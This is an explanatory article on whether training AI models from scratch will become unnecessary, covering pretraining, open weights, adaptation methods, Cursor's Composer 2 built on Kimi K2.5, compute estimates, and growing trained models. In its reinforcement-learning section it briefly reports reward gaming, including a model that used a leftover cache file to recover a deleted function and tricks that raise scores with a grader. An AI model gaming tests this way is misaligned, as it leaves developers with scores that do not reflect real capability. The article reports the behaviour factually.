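# Will training AI models from scratch become unnecessary?

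## What does "training from scratch" mean, and what exactly is being claimed?

Training an AI model from scratch means starting with a network full of random numbers and adjusting them until the network does something useful. Most organisations that build a model today instead take one that somebody else has trained and train it further on their own material. Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and tax information, spent $40 million on its first in-house model and mentioned only an "open-source foundation" when announcing it. Constantin (2026), in *Thomson Reuters built its own AI model on Alibaba's Qwen*, reported that the company's chief technology officer had identified the foundation as Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cases like this raise the question of whether only a handful of companies, or eventually none, will continue to train models from scratch.

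### From random numbers to a product

Olmo 3 is a convenient model to follow from start to finish because the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, published almost everything about how it made the model. The larger version has 32 billion weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine what the network outputs for a given text. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, which are short words and pieces of longer ones, and gives each token a number. The network then takes a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

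With random weights, those probabilities are useless. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, improves them. The training program runs real text through the network, checks how much probability the network gave to each token that followed, and slightly adjusts all the weights in the direction that would have raised that probability. The score for one token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that followed. The pretraining loss is the average of these scores over a large body of text, so lower is better. A network that gives equal probability to 100,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.5 (with natural logarithms). One whose uncertainty is equivalent, on average, to choosing among ten equally likely tokens has a loss of about 2.3. Perplexity expresses the loss as this equivalent number of choices, so in this example it falls from 100,000 before training to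 10 after.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model was trained in this way on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. The team then did two "midtraining" runs of 100 billion tokens each on better-chosen text, heavy on mathematics, code and question answering, and merged the resulting weights. Training on another 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000. The result is a base model, which continues a text plausibly and holds a great deal of knowledge but is not yet a good assistant.

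Post-training turns it into one. For the version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the team first fine-tuned the base model on about 2.25 million worked examples. It then used some 200,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, to push the model towards the better kind. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts (for example, by running tests on code), and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

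Olmo 3's base model took about 47 days to train and its post-training took about nine, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this cost $2.75 million, excluding the research behind the recipe. Anyone who starts from the finished base skips the 47 days, which is most of the appeal of adaptation. But Olmo 3 is a fairly small model, and post-training can run longer than nine days. The team later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, and performance was still improving when they stopped.

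To start from another developer's base model, a company needs its weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) says a model has open weights when its developer releases the trained weights for anyone to download and run, and reserves "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code. Olmo 3 includes both, which is unusual. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. So a company that downloads a typical open-weight model can train it further, but cannot repeat the pretraining with one thing changed. Sometimes even the base model is unavailable. Alibaba, for instance, released the 32-billion-weight Qwen 3 only in its post-trained form.

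### How adaptation became normal

For most of the 2010s, a team that wanted both a translator and a spam filter would usually train two networks, each from random weights, on examples that people had labelled for that task. In 2021 Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, still described the field this way. He wrote in *Introducing Pathways* that AI systems often start afresh for each new problem, with parameters initiated "literally with random numbers".

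There were already large exceptions by then. Computer vision researchers had for years reused networks trained on a big collection of labelled photographs, and language researchers had reused word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The bigger change came in 2018 with OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT. Both teams pretrained a whole network on unlabelled text (GPT by predicting the next word, BERT by filling in blanks) and then fine-tuned it for each task with a comparatively small set of labelled examples. Two years later, OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could perform some new tasks from a description in the prompt, with no further training.

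*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by a group at Stanford, named such models "foundation models". The word "foundation" was meant to suggest something incomplete that others build on. The report noted that almost every leading language system was already an adaptation of BERT or one of a few similar models. It predicted that applications in other fields would also come to rest on a few models, since similar networks were spreading to images, speech, proteins and molecules. The report called this homogenization, and it means that both improvements and flaws in a shared model reach everything built on it.

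Sharing also makes economic sense. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that models this expensive must be put to many uses before they recover their cost.

### What a developer can borrow

Whether a model's weights were trained from scratch is nearly a yes-or-no question, but developers can borrow other things besides weights. Olmo 3, for example, counts as trained from scratch by any ordinary standard, though its developers still borrowed a good deal from others.

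| What a developer can borrow | What comes with it | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whatever the earlier training put into them | Not borrowed |
| Architecture | The plan of the network: its kinds of layer and how they connect | A version of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary, and how efficiently it covers each language | Derived from one of OpenAI's |
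| Vision component | A network, already trained, that turns images into a form the language model can use | None; the model handles only text |
| Text written by another model | Some of that model's skills and habits | Much of the post-training data |

Hardly anyone objects if a model trained "from scratch" reuses an existing architecture, which is public knowledge and contains nothing learned. Reusing a vision component is more contentious because it consists of trained weights, even if they are a small part of the whole model. A borrowed vision component was one of the points at issue in South Korea's dispute over which national models were truly "from scratch".

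Text written by another model is the hardest case. Training on it is a form of distillation, and it can pass on a lot from that model without copying any weights. The Olmo team took most of its worked examples of reasoning from two Chinese models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For the preference pairs, it used a large Qwen 3 model to write the better answers and a very small one to write the worse ones. Some of the generated text had to be removed, and Ettinger and colleagues describe filtering out examples that mentioned other developers, as well as reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values.

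A model still usually counts as trained from scratch if its weights started out random, whatever else its makers borrowed. This definition is sensible because pretraining uses most of the computation. But it means a model trained "from scratch" can still depend heavily on a model that someone else trained earlier.

### Three claims that sound alike

Somebody who says that training from scratch is on its way out may mean any of these:

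- Most organisations will not need to pretrain, because they can adapt another developer's model.
- Even the companies competing to build the most capable models will not need to.
- Nobody will need to, because developers can go on extending the models that already exist.

None of these claims is the same as the "end of pretraining" that people discussed in late 2024. That phrase referred to reports, which Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected, that the leading companies' latest and largest training runs had been disappointing. A company that believed those reports could still train each new model from scratch, but it would have less reason to make the next one bigger.

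Many people claim that **most organisations** will not need to train models from scratch. One is Eoghan McCabe, who runs Intercom, a customer-service software company that in March 2026 replaced the commercial model at the centre of its product with one of its own. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* says it is "not hard to see pre-training as a commodity of sorts" and that the frontier will move to post-training. McCabe had a product to sell, and Intercom had made its model by post-training an open-weight one, which it declined to name to VentureBeat. Dean, who has no obvious interest in playing down pretraining, seems to expect something similar. According to a summary in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, he said in a 2025 talk that the largest and most capable models will be limited to a handful of well-resourced players, and that distillation is among the techniques that will spread the benefits.

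The relevant evidence is mostly commercial. The claim holds if firms that adapt existing models keep getting what they need for less than training from scratch would cost them. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* describes an exception. Datadog, which monitors other companies' computer systems, pretrained its own model on its enormous store of time-stamped measurements. It would take many such exceptions to make "most" false. A bigger threat is that good open weights stop being available, since the claim depends on somebody continuing to provide them on acceptable terms.

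The claim also depends on what "pretrain" means. Thomson Reuters first tried light fine-tuning, which improved the targeted tasks but made other abilities worse. It now continues pretraining an open-weight model on its own data before several rounds of post-training, according to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026). The company therefore still does some pretraining, even though it doesn't start from random weights.

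Fewer people claim that companies at the frontier will no longer need to train from scratch, and those who come closest qualify the claim. McCabe's post concedes that the frontier labs "still have the very best models". In Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, a speaker from Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, says that post-training can now bring open models to frontier level, though "maybe not general frontier intelligence". Both are talking about one kind of work at a time. In general ability, a company that starts from open weights starts behind. Mozilla put the average gap between open and closed models at about four months in September 2026, and post-training would have to close that gap before it could put the company ahead.

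The most interesting evidence for the claim comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries. It says that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. If that's right, a leading company can go a surprisingly long time without a new base, but this doesn't show that it will never need another. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o itself, and SemiAnalysis adds that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining over the same period. Stronger evidence would be a model that leads on general ability with a base that is several years old or came from a competitor. The claim looks weak as long as leading companies keep paying for new bases and getting improvements that more post-training of the old ones had not delivered.

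No prominent researcher or company appears to claim outright that nobody will need to train models from scratch, though several have hoped for something close to it. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that a developer who replaces each model with a new one trained from scratch throws away the computation that went into the old one. It calls finding a method that keeps the benefit of all past computation an important open challenge. *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners* (2022) reports that a language model could learn a series of new tasks and keep its performance on earlier ones if just 1% of the old examples stayed in the training data. Its authors hoped to open the way to models that "do not have to be retrained all over again".

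Andrea Gesmundo of Google went furthest, proposing in *A Continual Development Methodology for Large-scale Multitask Dynamic ML Systems* (2022) to continuously enrich "a single unbounded intelligent system" instead of running the usual cycle of separate experiments. To add a task, the method copies some layers of an existing model and trains the copies, while the layers shared with other tasks stay frozen. The resulting system handled 124 tasks at close to the best quality then available, but all of them were image classification, and the system started from an image model pretrained in the ordinary way.

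In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), computer scientist Colin Raffel complained that pretrained models "are never updated" and proposed that communities maintain them the way programmers maintain open-source software, with numbered versions. This is the most developed plan for updating existing models, but it still allows starting over, since a major release could "completely replace the existing model and its parameters".

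Evidence for the strong claim would be a single model whose weights developers carried through many rounds of new data, larger sizes and changed designs, and which matched a model trained from scratch each time for less money. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) reports a small-scale version of this. The experimenters began with a network that could sort small images into 50 classes, then added five classes at a time, ten times. At each step, the continuing network reached the accuracy of one trained from scratch on all the classes so far. In total, it took much less computation than all the from-scratch networks together.

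That comparison assumes that someone wants a working model at every step. The continuing network had gone through more training in total than any single network trained from scratch, so somebody who needed only the last model would have done better to wait and train it once. AI companies do want a working model at every step, which favours extension. But ten small additions to an image classifier are weak evidence for "indefinitely", and one developer with a good reason to start over would be enough to refute the claim. A milder version, in which fresh starts become rare without disappearing, is harder to refute and seems closer to what these researchers had in mind.

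## How is an existing model adapted, and how much compute does it take?

All three claims depend on how much further training can change a model and how much compute it takes. Developers have five main methods and often use several on the same model. Each method runs data through the network and adjusts weights, as pretraining does. The methods differ in the data they use, which weights they can change and how the training program scores the output.

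### Full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data consists of pairs of a prompt and a good answer, such as an article and its summary. Training reduces the same loss as in pretraining, but the loss is usually computed only on the answer's tokens. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, so the result is a complete new model the same size as the original.

The usual estimate of the computation is

C = 6ND

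where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens and *C* is the total in FLOP (one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication). Running one token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2*N*. Working backwards to find out how the weights should change takes about 4*N*. Half of that traces the error back through the layers, and the other half calculates the adjustment to each weight. For Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It leaves out most of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, so it comes out too low for very long documents.

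The same formula applies to fine-tuning, but *D* is much smaller. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on ten million tokens would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the speed and price of the original run, that is about two chip-hours, or $4.

Memory is the harder problem, because for every weight the training program also stores the latest adjustment and running averages of earlier ones, and all of these numbers have to fit on the chips at once. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts the requirement at 1.2 terabytes for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Each fine-tuned copy takes another 350 gigabytes of storage.

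### LoRA

Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, to avoid this. It uses the same data and scoring but leaves the original weights unchanged.

Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. One of GPT-3's attention matrices, *W*, has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, so it contains about 151 million weights. LoRA freezes *W* and replaces it in the calculation with

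W + BA

where *B* has 12,288 rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 12,288 columns. The developer chooses *r*, called the rank. If *r* is 4, then *A* and *B* have 49,152 numbers each. Training therefore adjusts 98,304 numbers instead of 151 million, or about 0.065% as many.

The product *BA* is the same size as *W*, but each of its rows has to be a mixture of the same four rows. Hu and colleagues guessed that the changes a model needs for a new task are simple enough to take this form, and they were largely right on the tasks they tried. On RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million weights, LoRA trained 0.8 million numbers and averaged 89.0 on a standard set of language tests, compared with 88.9 for full fine-tuning.

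*B* starts out as all zeros, so at first *BA* is zero and the model behaves exactly as before. After training, the developer can add *BA* to *W*, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. Or the developer can keep *A* and *B* in a separate file and swap it for another when the task changes. For GPT-3 such a file took up 35 megabytes, so storing the original model and a hundred of these files took about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies of the model.

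LoRA also cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, but it saves much less computation. Every token still has to pass through all the frozen weights, and the error still has to travel back through them. LoRA skips only the calculation of an adjustment for each frozen weight, which reduces the computation from 6*ND* to about 4*ND*. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, also puts it at roughly 67% of the original. In practice, Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 at 43.1 tokens per second per chip with LoRA and 32.5 without it, so LoRA took about a quarter less time for the same number of tokens. LoRA runs therefore take little compute mostly because people use them with little data, often on small models.

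LoRA's small matrices can hold only a limited amount of information. In *Recap*, a summary of the same experiments, erenovic (2025) explains that LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning on medium-sized datasets if developers apply it throughout the network, but can run out of capacity on very large ones. A company that wants its model to learn a whole new field or language therefore usually changes all the weights.

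### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains the model to predict ordinary text again, with no prompts or answers. The developer feeds in billions or trillions of tokens of, say, German text or legal documents, and gets a base model with more knowledge of German or law. Simply carrying on where pretraining stopped works badly, for two reasons.

One problem is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. In a typical pretraining run, the rate rises quickly at the start and then declines to perhaps a tenth of its peak, so that the weights can settle. But if training on new text continues at that low rate, the weights hardly move and the model learns little. The remedy is to raise the learning rate again ("re-warming") when the new data arrive, which *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) studied on a model with 410 million weights.

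Raising the learning rate worsens the other problem, catastrophic forgetting, because larger steps on new text can undo what the model learned from the old text. Researchers can reduce forgetting by mixing some of the old data into the new (called replay), so that the updates also help preserve the model's predictions on old text.

The standard recipe is to raise the learning rate, lower it again over the course of the run, and mix some of the old data in with the new. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They took models already trained on one large English dataset and continued training them on either another English dataset or a German one. Old data made up 5% of the tokens when the new data were English and 25% when they were German. They compared these models with ones trained from scratch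 on the old and new data together. At 405 million weights, the continued models matched those trained from scratch in final loss and average test score for both kinds of new data. At 10 billion weights, the researchers tested only the English data and got the same result.

The saving follows from 6*ND*, because compute is proportional to the number of training tokens, *D*. If the old and new datasets are the same size, retraining on both takes twice as much compute as continuing training on the new one. Replay doesn't add compute in this comparison, because the old tokens replace some of the new ones.

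The best settings depend on the developer's priorities. A higher peak learning rate helps the model adapt to new data but makes it forget more of the old. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest trying several proportions of old data in short runs, since the differences show up early. Developers who adapt a downloaded model usually don't have the old data, and the best substitute is public text that resembles it.

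A developer who plans ahead can avoid most of the re-warming by keeping the learning rate high and lowering it only on a side branch when it needs a finished model. To train further, it resumes from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) made before the rate fell. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did something close to this in 2024. It took a checkpoint of its DeepSeek-V2 model from before the learning rate fell and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens, 30% of them from the original mix. The model became much better at programming and kept most of its ability with ordinary language.

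Moonshot, another Chinese company, has more recently adapted a model on a larger scale. It trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens of text (Bai, Bao and colleagues, *Kimi K2*, 2025). For the next version, it took a checkpoint from near the end of that run and trained it on about as many tokens again, this time including images and video. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes the new data as an extension of the old mix, with fresh material, more code and a limit on how often any source could repeat. This amounts to replay on a huge scale, which was easy for Moonshot because it owned the original data.

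K2.5 was first trained on images after nearly all of K2's training on text, and Moonshot's own tests suggest that this order made it slightly worse. With the total amounts of text and images held fixed, a model trained on images from the beginning scored 43.8 on visual reasoning, while one trained on them only in the last fifth of training scored 39.0. Moonshot apparently thought that reusing K2 was worth more than training in the ideal order.

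### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs only problems and a way to score the model's attempts, not ready-made answers. Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, described one way to produce such problems in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a post about its latest coding model. An AI agent takes a working program that comes with a large set of tests and deletes one feature without breaking the rest. The model being trained then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests show whether it succeeded.

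For each problem the model makes several attempts, and the training program compares each one with the group's average. Suppose that two attempts out of eight pass, and a pass earns a reward of 1. The average is 0.25, so the two that passed score +0.75 and the six that failed score −0.25. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts a little more likely and every token in the failed ones a little less likely. In the version that Moonshot used for K2.5, training tries to maximise this quantity, averaged over all the tokens:

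(p_new / p_old) × (r − r̄) − τ × (log(p_new / p_old))²

Here *r* is the attempt's reward and *r̄* is the average for the group. *p_old* is the token's probability when the model wrote the attempt, and *p_new* is its probability after the update. The first part rewards a shift towards better-than-average attempts. The second part is a penalty for changing the probability a lot in either direction, and τ sets its strength. Moonshot also ignored any token whose probability had already changed too much, and found this essential for keeping long runs stable.

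If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Problems that are too easy therefore waste computation, and a developer must keep finding harder ones as the model improves. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks to train Composer 2.5 as it used for its predecessor.

Scoring is harder when there are no tests to run. For open-ended requests, Moonshot had another model grade the answers against written criteria. It used several sets to make it harder for K2.5 to learn tricks that raise its score with one grader. Models can also find ways around tests. In one of Cursor's tasks, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like.

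Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute for each thing learned. Generating a token takes about 2*N* FLOP and training on it takes another 6*N*, so each token of an attempt takes about 8*N*. An attempt can run to 100,000 tokens, and a pass or fail at the end provides roughly one bit of information. Having so little to learn from each attempt probably explains why LoRA works so well for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab found that even *r* = 1 could match full training when the reward depended only on the final result. Developers with large budgets still often change every weight, as Cursor does.

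### Distillation

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer fine-tunes one model, the student, on answers generated by another, the teacher. Moonshot generated fine-tuning examples for K2.5 this way, using both K2 and its reasoning version, along with several specialised in-house models. This method needs only the teacher's answers, so developers can also use competitors' models as teachers, which has led to disputes.

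A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities can pass more information to the student. For example, where the teacher wrote "large", it may have given "large" a probability of 60% and "big" 35%. The text shows only "large", but a student trained to match all the probabilities also learns that "big" was a likely alternative.

In on-policy distillation, the student model generates text and the teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given at each point. The student then gets feedback on every token it generates, instead of one score at the end. Thinking Machines Lab has reported that this can be 50 to 100 times faster than reinforcement learning from final results, but it requires a teacher that can already do the task.

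Cursor does without a separate teacher by giving the model a hint and using its new probabilities as the teacher's. Suppose Composer 2.5, several hundred steps into a task, tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. It gets an error message and carries on, and the mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor's training program inserts a list of the available tools just before the mistake. With this hint, the same model gives the bad choice a lower probability and the valid ones a higher probability. Training then moves the model, without the hint, towards those probabilities for that one step.

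### How Cursor made Composer 2

Cursor made its previous model, Composer 2, by applying most of these methods in turn. The company started from Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model that has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Only these active weights count towards *N* in the formula, so K2.5 takes about as much compute per token to train as Olmo 3, although it has more than thirty times as many weights.

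The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, explains how the company chose its base model. The team compared K2.5 with two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. K2.5 did best on questions about programming, answering 83.2% correctly. DeepSeek V3.2 was better at predicting the code in Cursor's private codebase and at keeping track of a file through many edits. Cursor chose K2.5 for its overall strength and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. The team ignored how well the candidates worked as coding agents, since reinforcement learning would change that drastically.

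Cursor next continued pretraining the model, mostly on code. Moonshot published K2.5 only in its post-trained form, so Cursor seems to have gone back to plain text prediction with a model already trained as an assistant. Most of the compute in this stage went into sequences of about 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended the length to 256,000, because coding agents have to keep many files and tool results in context. Cursor then briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks.

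To test whether continued pretraining was worthwhile, the team tried it on a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They gave three copies different amounts of it, followed by identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards at the end. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't make continued pretraining redundant, though the test covered only three copies of one model.

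The last stage was reinforcement learning on the kinds of tasks Cursor's customers bring, such as fixing bugs, adding features and reorganising code. Each attempt ran on its own virtual computer with the same tools as the real product. Besides working code, Cursor rewarded good style and clear communication, and it penalised effort more heavily on easy tasks than on long ones. The model also learned to summarise its progress when it was running out of room in its context window. The final reward applied to these summaries too, which made the model less likely to leave out important details. Both the average result and the best of several attempts improved during this stage.

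Cursor did train a small part of Composer 2 from scratch. It added layers that predict several tokens ahead, which makes the model faster to run, and trained them to match the main model's predictions.

Adaptation helped most on the kind of work that Cursor trained for. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test, which uses real requests from its engineers, compared with 36.0 for K2.5 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 for K2.5 to 61.7 for Composer 2. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, is less certain. Cursor measured 65.1 for K2.5 and 73.7 for Composer 2, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for K2.5 with its own set-up.

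### How much of the compute was Cursor's?

Cursor did not mention K2.5 when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. After a developer spotted the name in the product's network traffic, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 was built on K2.5. He said that only about a quarter of the total compute had gone into the base model, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor's technical report doesn't give the total, but one can estimate it from Robinson's statement and Moonshot's token counts.

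Pretraining K2 took 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Turning K2 into K2.5 used 15 trillion tokens, then 500 billion and 200 billion more of longer material, or another 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The base model therefore took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that was a quarter of the total, Cursor's own training took the remaining 1.8 × 10²⁵ or so, three times as much as all of Moonshot's pretraining.

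Press reports differ on what Robinson was counting. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) also gives the figure as a share of compute, but The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives it as a quarter of the "pretraining". The pretraining version is very unlikely to be right, because Cursor would have needed about 94 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, six times as many as K2 had in its first run. Total compute makes more sense, and it suggests that most of Cursor's share went into reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training text.

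The statement came from Cursor, which had just been caught leaving out where its model came from and had good reason to stress its own contribution. Moonshot's congratulatory post, quoted in Willison (2026), mentions Cursor's "high-compute RL training" but gives no numbers. The estimate for the base is also low because it omits K2.5's post-training. Even so, Cursor's figure would have to be off by a factor of three for its share to be only as large as the base's.

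Cursor later published a similar breakdown for Composer 2.5, which started from the same K2.5 weights. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart that attributes 7.5% of the compute to K2, 7.5% to K2.5 and 85% to Cursor. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) also gives 85% for Cursor's share. The equal shares for the two Kimi stages agree with the token counts, which is some reason to trust the chart.

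| Training | Basis of the estimate | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot: random weights to K2 | 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Moonshot: K2 to K2.5 | 15.7 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Cursor: K2.5 to Composer 2 | Three quarters of the total | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Cursor: K2.5 to Composer 2.5 | 85% of the total | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

On these figures, starting from K2.5 saved Cursor about a quarter of the total computation behind Composer 2, along with the research and failed experiments needed to develop a new base model. That is a much smaller saving than the word "adaptation" suggests. Cursor has since begun to train a larger model from scratch.

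Cursor's share of the training for Composer 2 would have cost nearly $40 million at the speed and price of the Olmo 3 run. The real figure may well be lower, because Cursor used newer chips and did much of the arithmetic at lower precision. At the other extreme, researchers in 2025 used LoRA and reinforcement learning to improve the mathematical reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion weights. Their best version costs about $9 to reproduce, and all the experiments in the paper together cost $798.

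## Can a trained model be enlarged or redesigned without starting over?

Further training changes a model's weights but usually not its design. K2.5 would still have about a trillion weights, in the arrangement Moonshot chose, however long Cursor trained it. To keep extending one model indefinitely, developers would also have to enlarge it and add new parts as better designs appeared.

### Adding neurons

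Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, showed how to widen a trained network without changing its output. A neuron in such a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. (If the total is negative, it outputs zero.) Take a network with two inputs, *x₁* = 1 and *x₂* = 2, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = 1·x₁ + 1·x₂ = 3

h₂ = 2·x₁ + 1·x₂ = 4

y = 5·h₁ + 6·h₂ = 39

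Now add a third neuron, *h₃*, as an exact copy of *h₂*. If both copies kept the outgoing weight of 6, the network would count the same signal twice and output 63. So each copy gets half:

y = 5·h₁ + 3·h₂ + 3·h₃ = 15 + 12 + 12 = 39

The widened network gives the same output as the original for any input, because *h₂* and *h₃* are always equal and their outgoing weights still add up to 6. To make a network deeper, Chen and colleagues inserted layers that at first pass their input through unchanged. They tested both methods on a network that classifies photographs. A widened network reached the same final accuracy as one trained from random weights, but sooner.

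Exact copies, however, stay identical during training. *h₂* and *h₃* receive the same inputs and have the same outgoing weights, so training adjusts both in the same way, and the network's three neurons can do only what two could. Chen and colleagues therefore added a little random noise to the copies so that they would become different.

### How much noise?

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *μpscaling Small Models*, worked out how to choose the noise and the learning rate. They first proved that a network widened with exact copies can train just as the original would. Suppose a developer duplicates both neurons in the example, then doubles the learning rate for the weights leading into them and halves it for the weights leading out. The wider network will then produce the same outputs as the original at every step of further training. Without noise, enlarging the model therefore takes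 more compute but gives the same results as continuing to train the small one.

If there is too little noise, the extra neurons add almost nothing, but too much overwhelms what the small model had learned. Finding the right amount takes trial runs, which would use up the savings if done at full size. Ma and colleagues avoided full-size trials by using μP, an existing theory that gives rules for adjusting a network's settings to its width, so that settings found on a narrow network also work on a wide one. They showed that the theory also covers networks widened partway through training. For most weights, the noise should shrink with the square root of the width, so a network ten times as wide needs noise about a third as large.

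In their main language experiment, they tried 25 combinations of noise and learning rate on a tiny version of GPT-2, an old OpenAI design. They then used the best combination on a version ten times as wide, which they enlarged from roughly 0.6 billion weights to 2.3 billion and trained on 5 billion tokens. The noise initially made the model worse than it had been before enlargement, but it recovered within a few steps. With 17% of the computation, it reached the final loss of a same-sized model trained from scratch.

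That figure treats the small model as free, which is reasonable for a model that somebody else has published. Ma and colleagues also made the comparison with the small model's training included. They did the same for an image classifier (ResNet) and for a simple network that predicts forest types, which they trained with two different algorithms. The table gives the computation in TFLOP, or trillions of FLOP:

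| Network | Small model | Enlarged model, until it matched | Total | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10,615,488 | 6,539,099 | 17,154,587 | 37,929,809 |
| ResNet | 66,547 | 132,985 | 199,532 | 265,970 |
| Forest types, first algorithm | 740 | 598 | 1,338 | 11,326 |
| Forest types, second algorithm | 740 | 3,031 | 3,771 | 11,326 |

Growing a model took less computation than training from scratch in every case, and less than half as much for GPT-2. The ResNet result is weaker than it looks because it is based on the loss on the training images. The network trained from scratch did better on new images, which are what matter for a classifier.

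The GPT-2 total also leaves out the 25 trial runs, which took another 19.7 million TFLOP. Ma and colleagues add these runs to the enlarged model's compute in one comparison and add the small model's training in another, but no comparison adds both. With both included, enlarging the model took 36.8 million TFLOP, only 3% less than training from scratch. The saving is this small partly because the experiment was small. Trial runs can stay small even when the final model is much larger, and 25 was probably more than necessary.

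The small scale also makes the results hard to apply to frontier models. Kimi K2's pretraining took tens of thousands of times as much computation as the GPT-2 run. The enlarged GPT-2 was also trained on only about two tokens per weight, compared with about 170 for Olmo 3, and starting from a trained model helps more when the training that follows is short.

### How far can a model grow?

In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) investigated when starting from a smaller trained model stops helping. They enlarged language models to as many as 1.2 billion weights, using a cruder method than Net2Net's. They multiplied the old weights by 0.4, placed them in a larger matrix of zeros, and added noise to every entry. This changes the model's output at first, but the enlarged models recovered quickly and ended up better than those made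 with Net2Net. Preserving the output exactly therefore seems unnecessary.

Doubling the number of weights was the most reliable choice. As the growth factor rose, the advantage over training from scratch shrank and eventually disappeared, probably because the old weights made up a smaller share of the new model.

The advantage also faded with longer training. It was clearest at or below 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Developers now often train for much longer, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run than a larger one of the same quality. If the trend holds for larger models, growth would give little or no advantage at Olmo 3's 170 tokens per weight. This may help explain why growth "remains largely absent from production pipelines", as Mallik and colleagues put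 it.

*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) found that the gains from reusing a small model level off when that model has already had a great deal of training.

### Adding layers

In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried growth on a much larger scale, mainly by adding layers. Each layer of a transformer adjusts the numbers it receives and passes the result on. A second copy of a layer therefore makes a similar adjustment, which changes the output without wrecking it.

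Stacking puts the copied layers after the originals, so 1-2-3-4 becomes 1-2-3-4-1-2-3-4, while copying in place puts each copy next to its original, giving 1-1-2-2-3-3-4-4. Most earlier projects used stacking, but Wang and colleagues found that copying in place works better once the small model has trained on more than about 20 tokens per active weight. By then, the weights in later layers are typically larger than those in earlier ones. Stacking puts a first layer directly after a last one, and in one of their models the size of the weights dropped at that join by about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers. Some of the model's further training then went into repairing the join.

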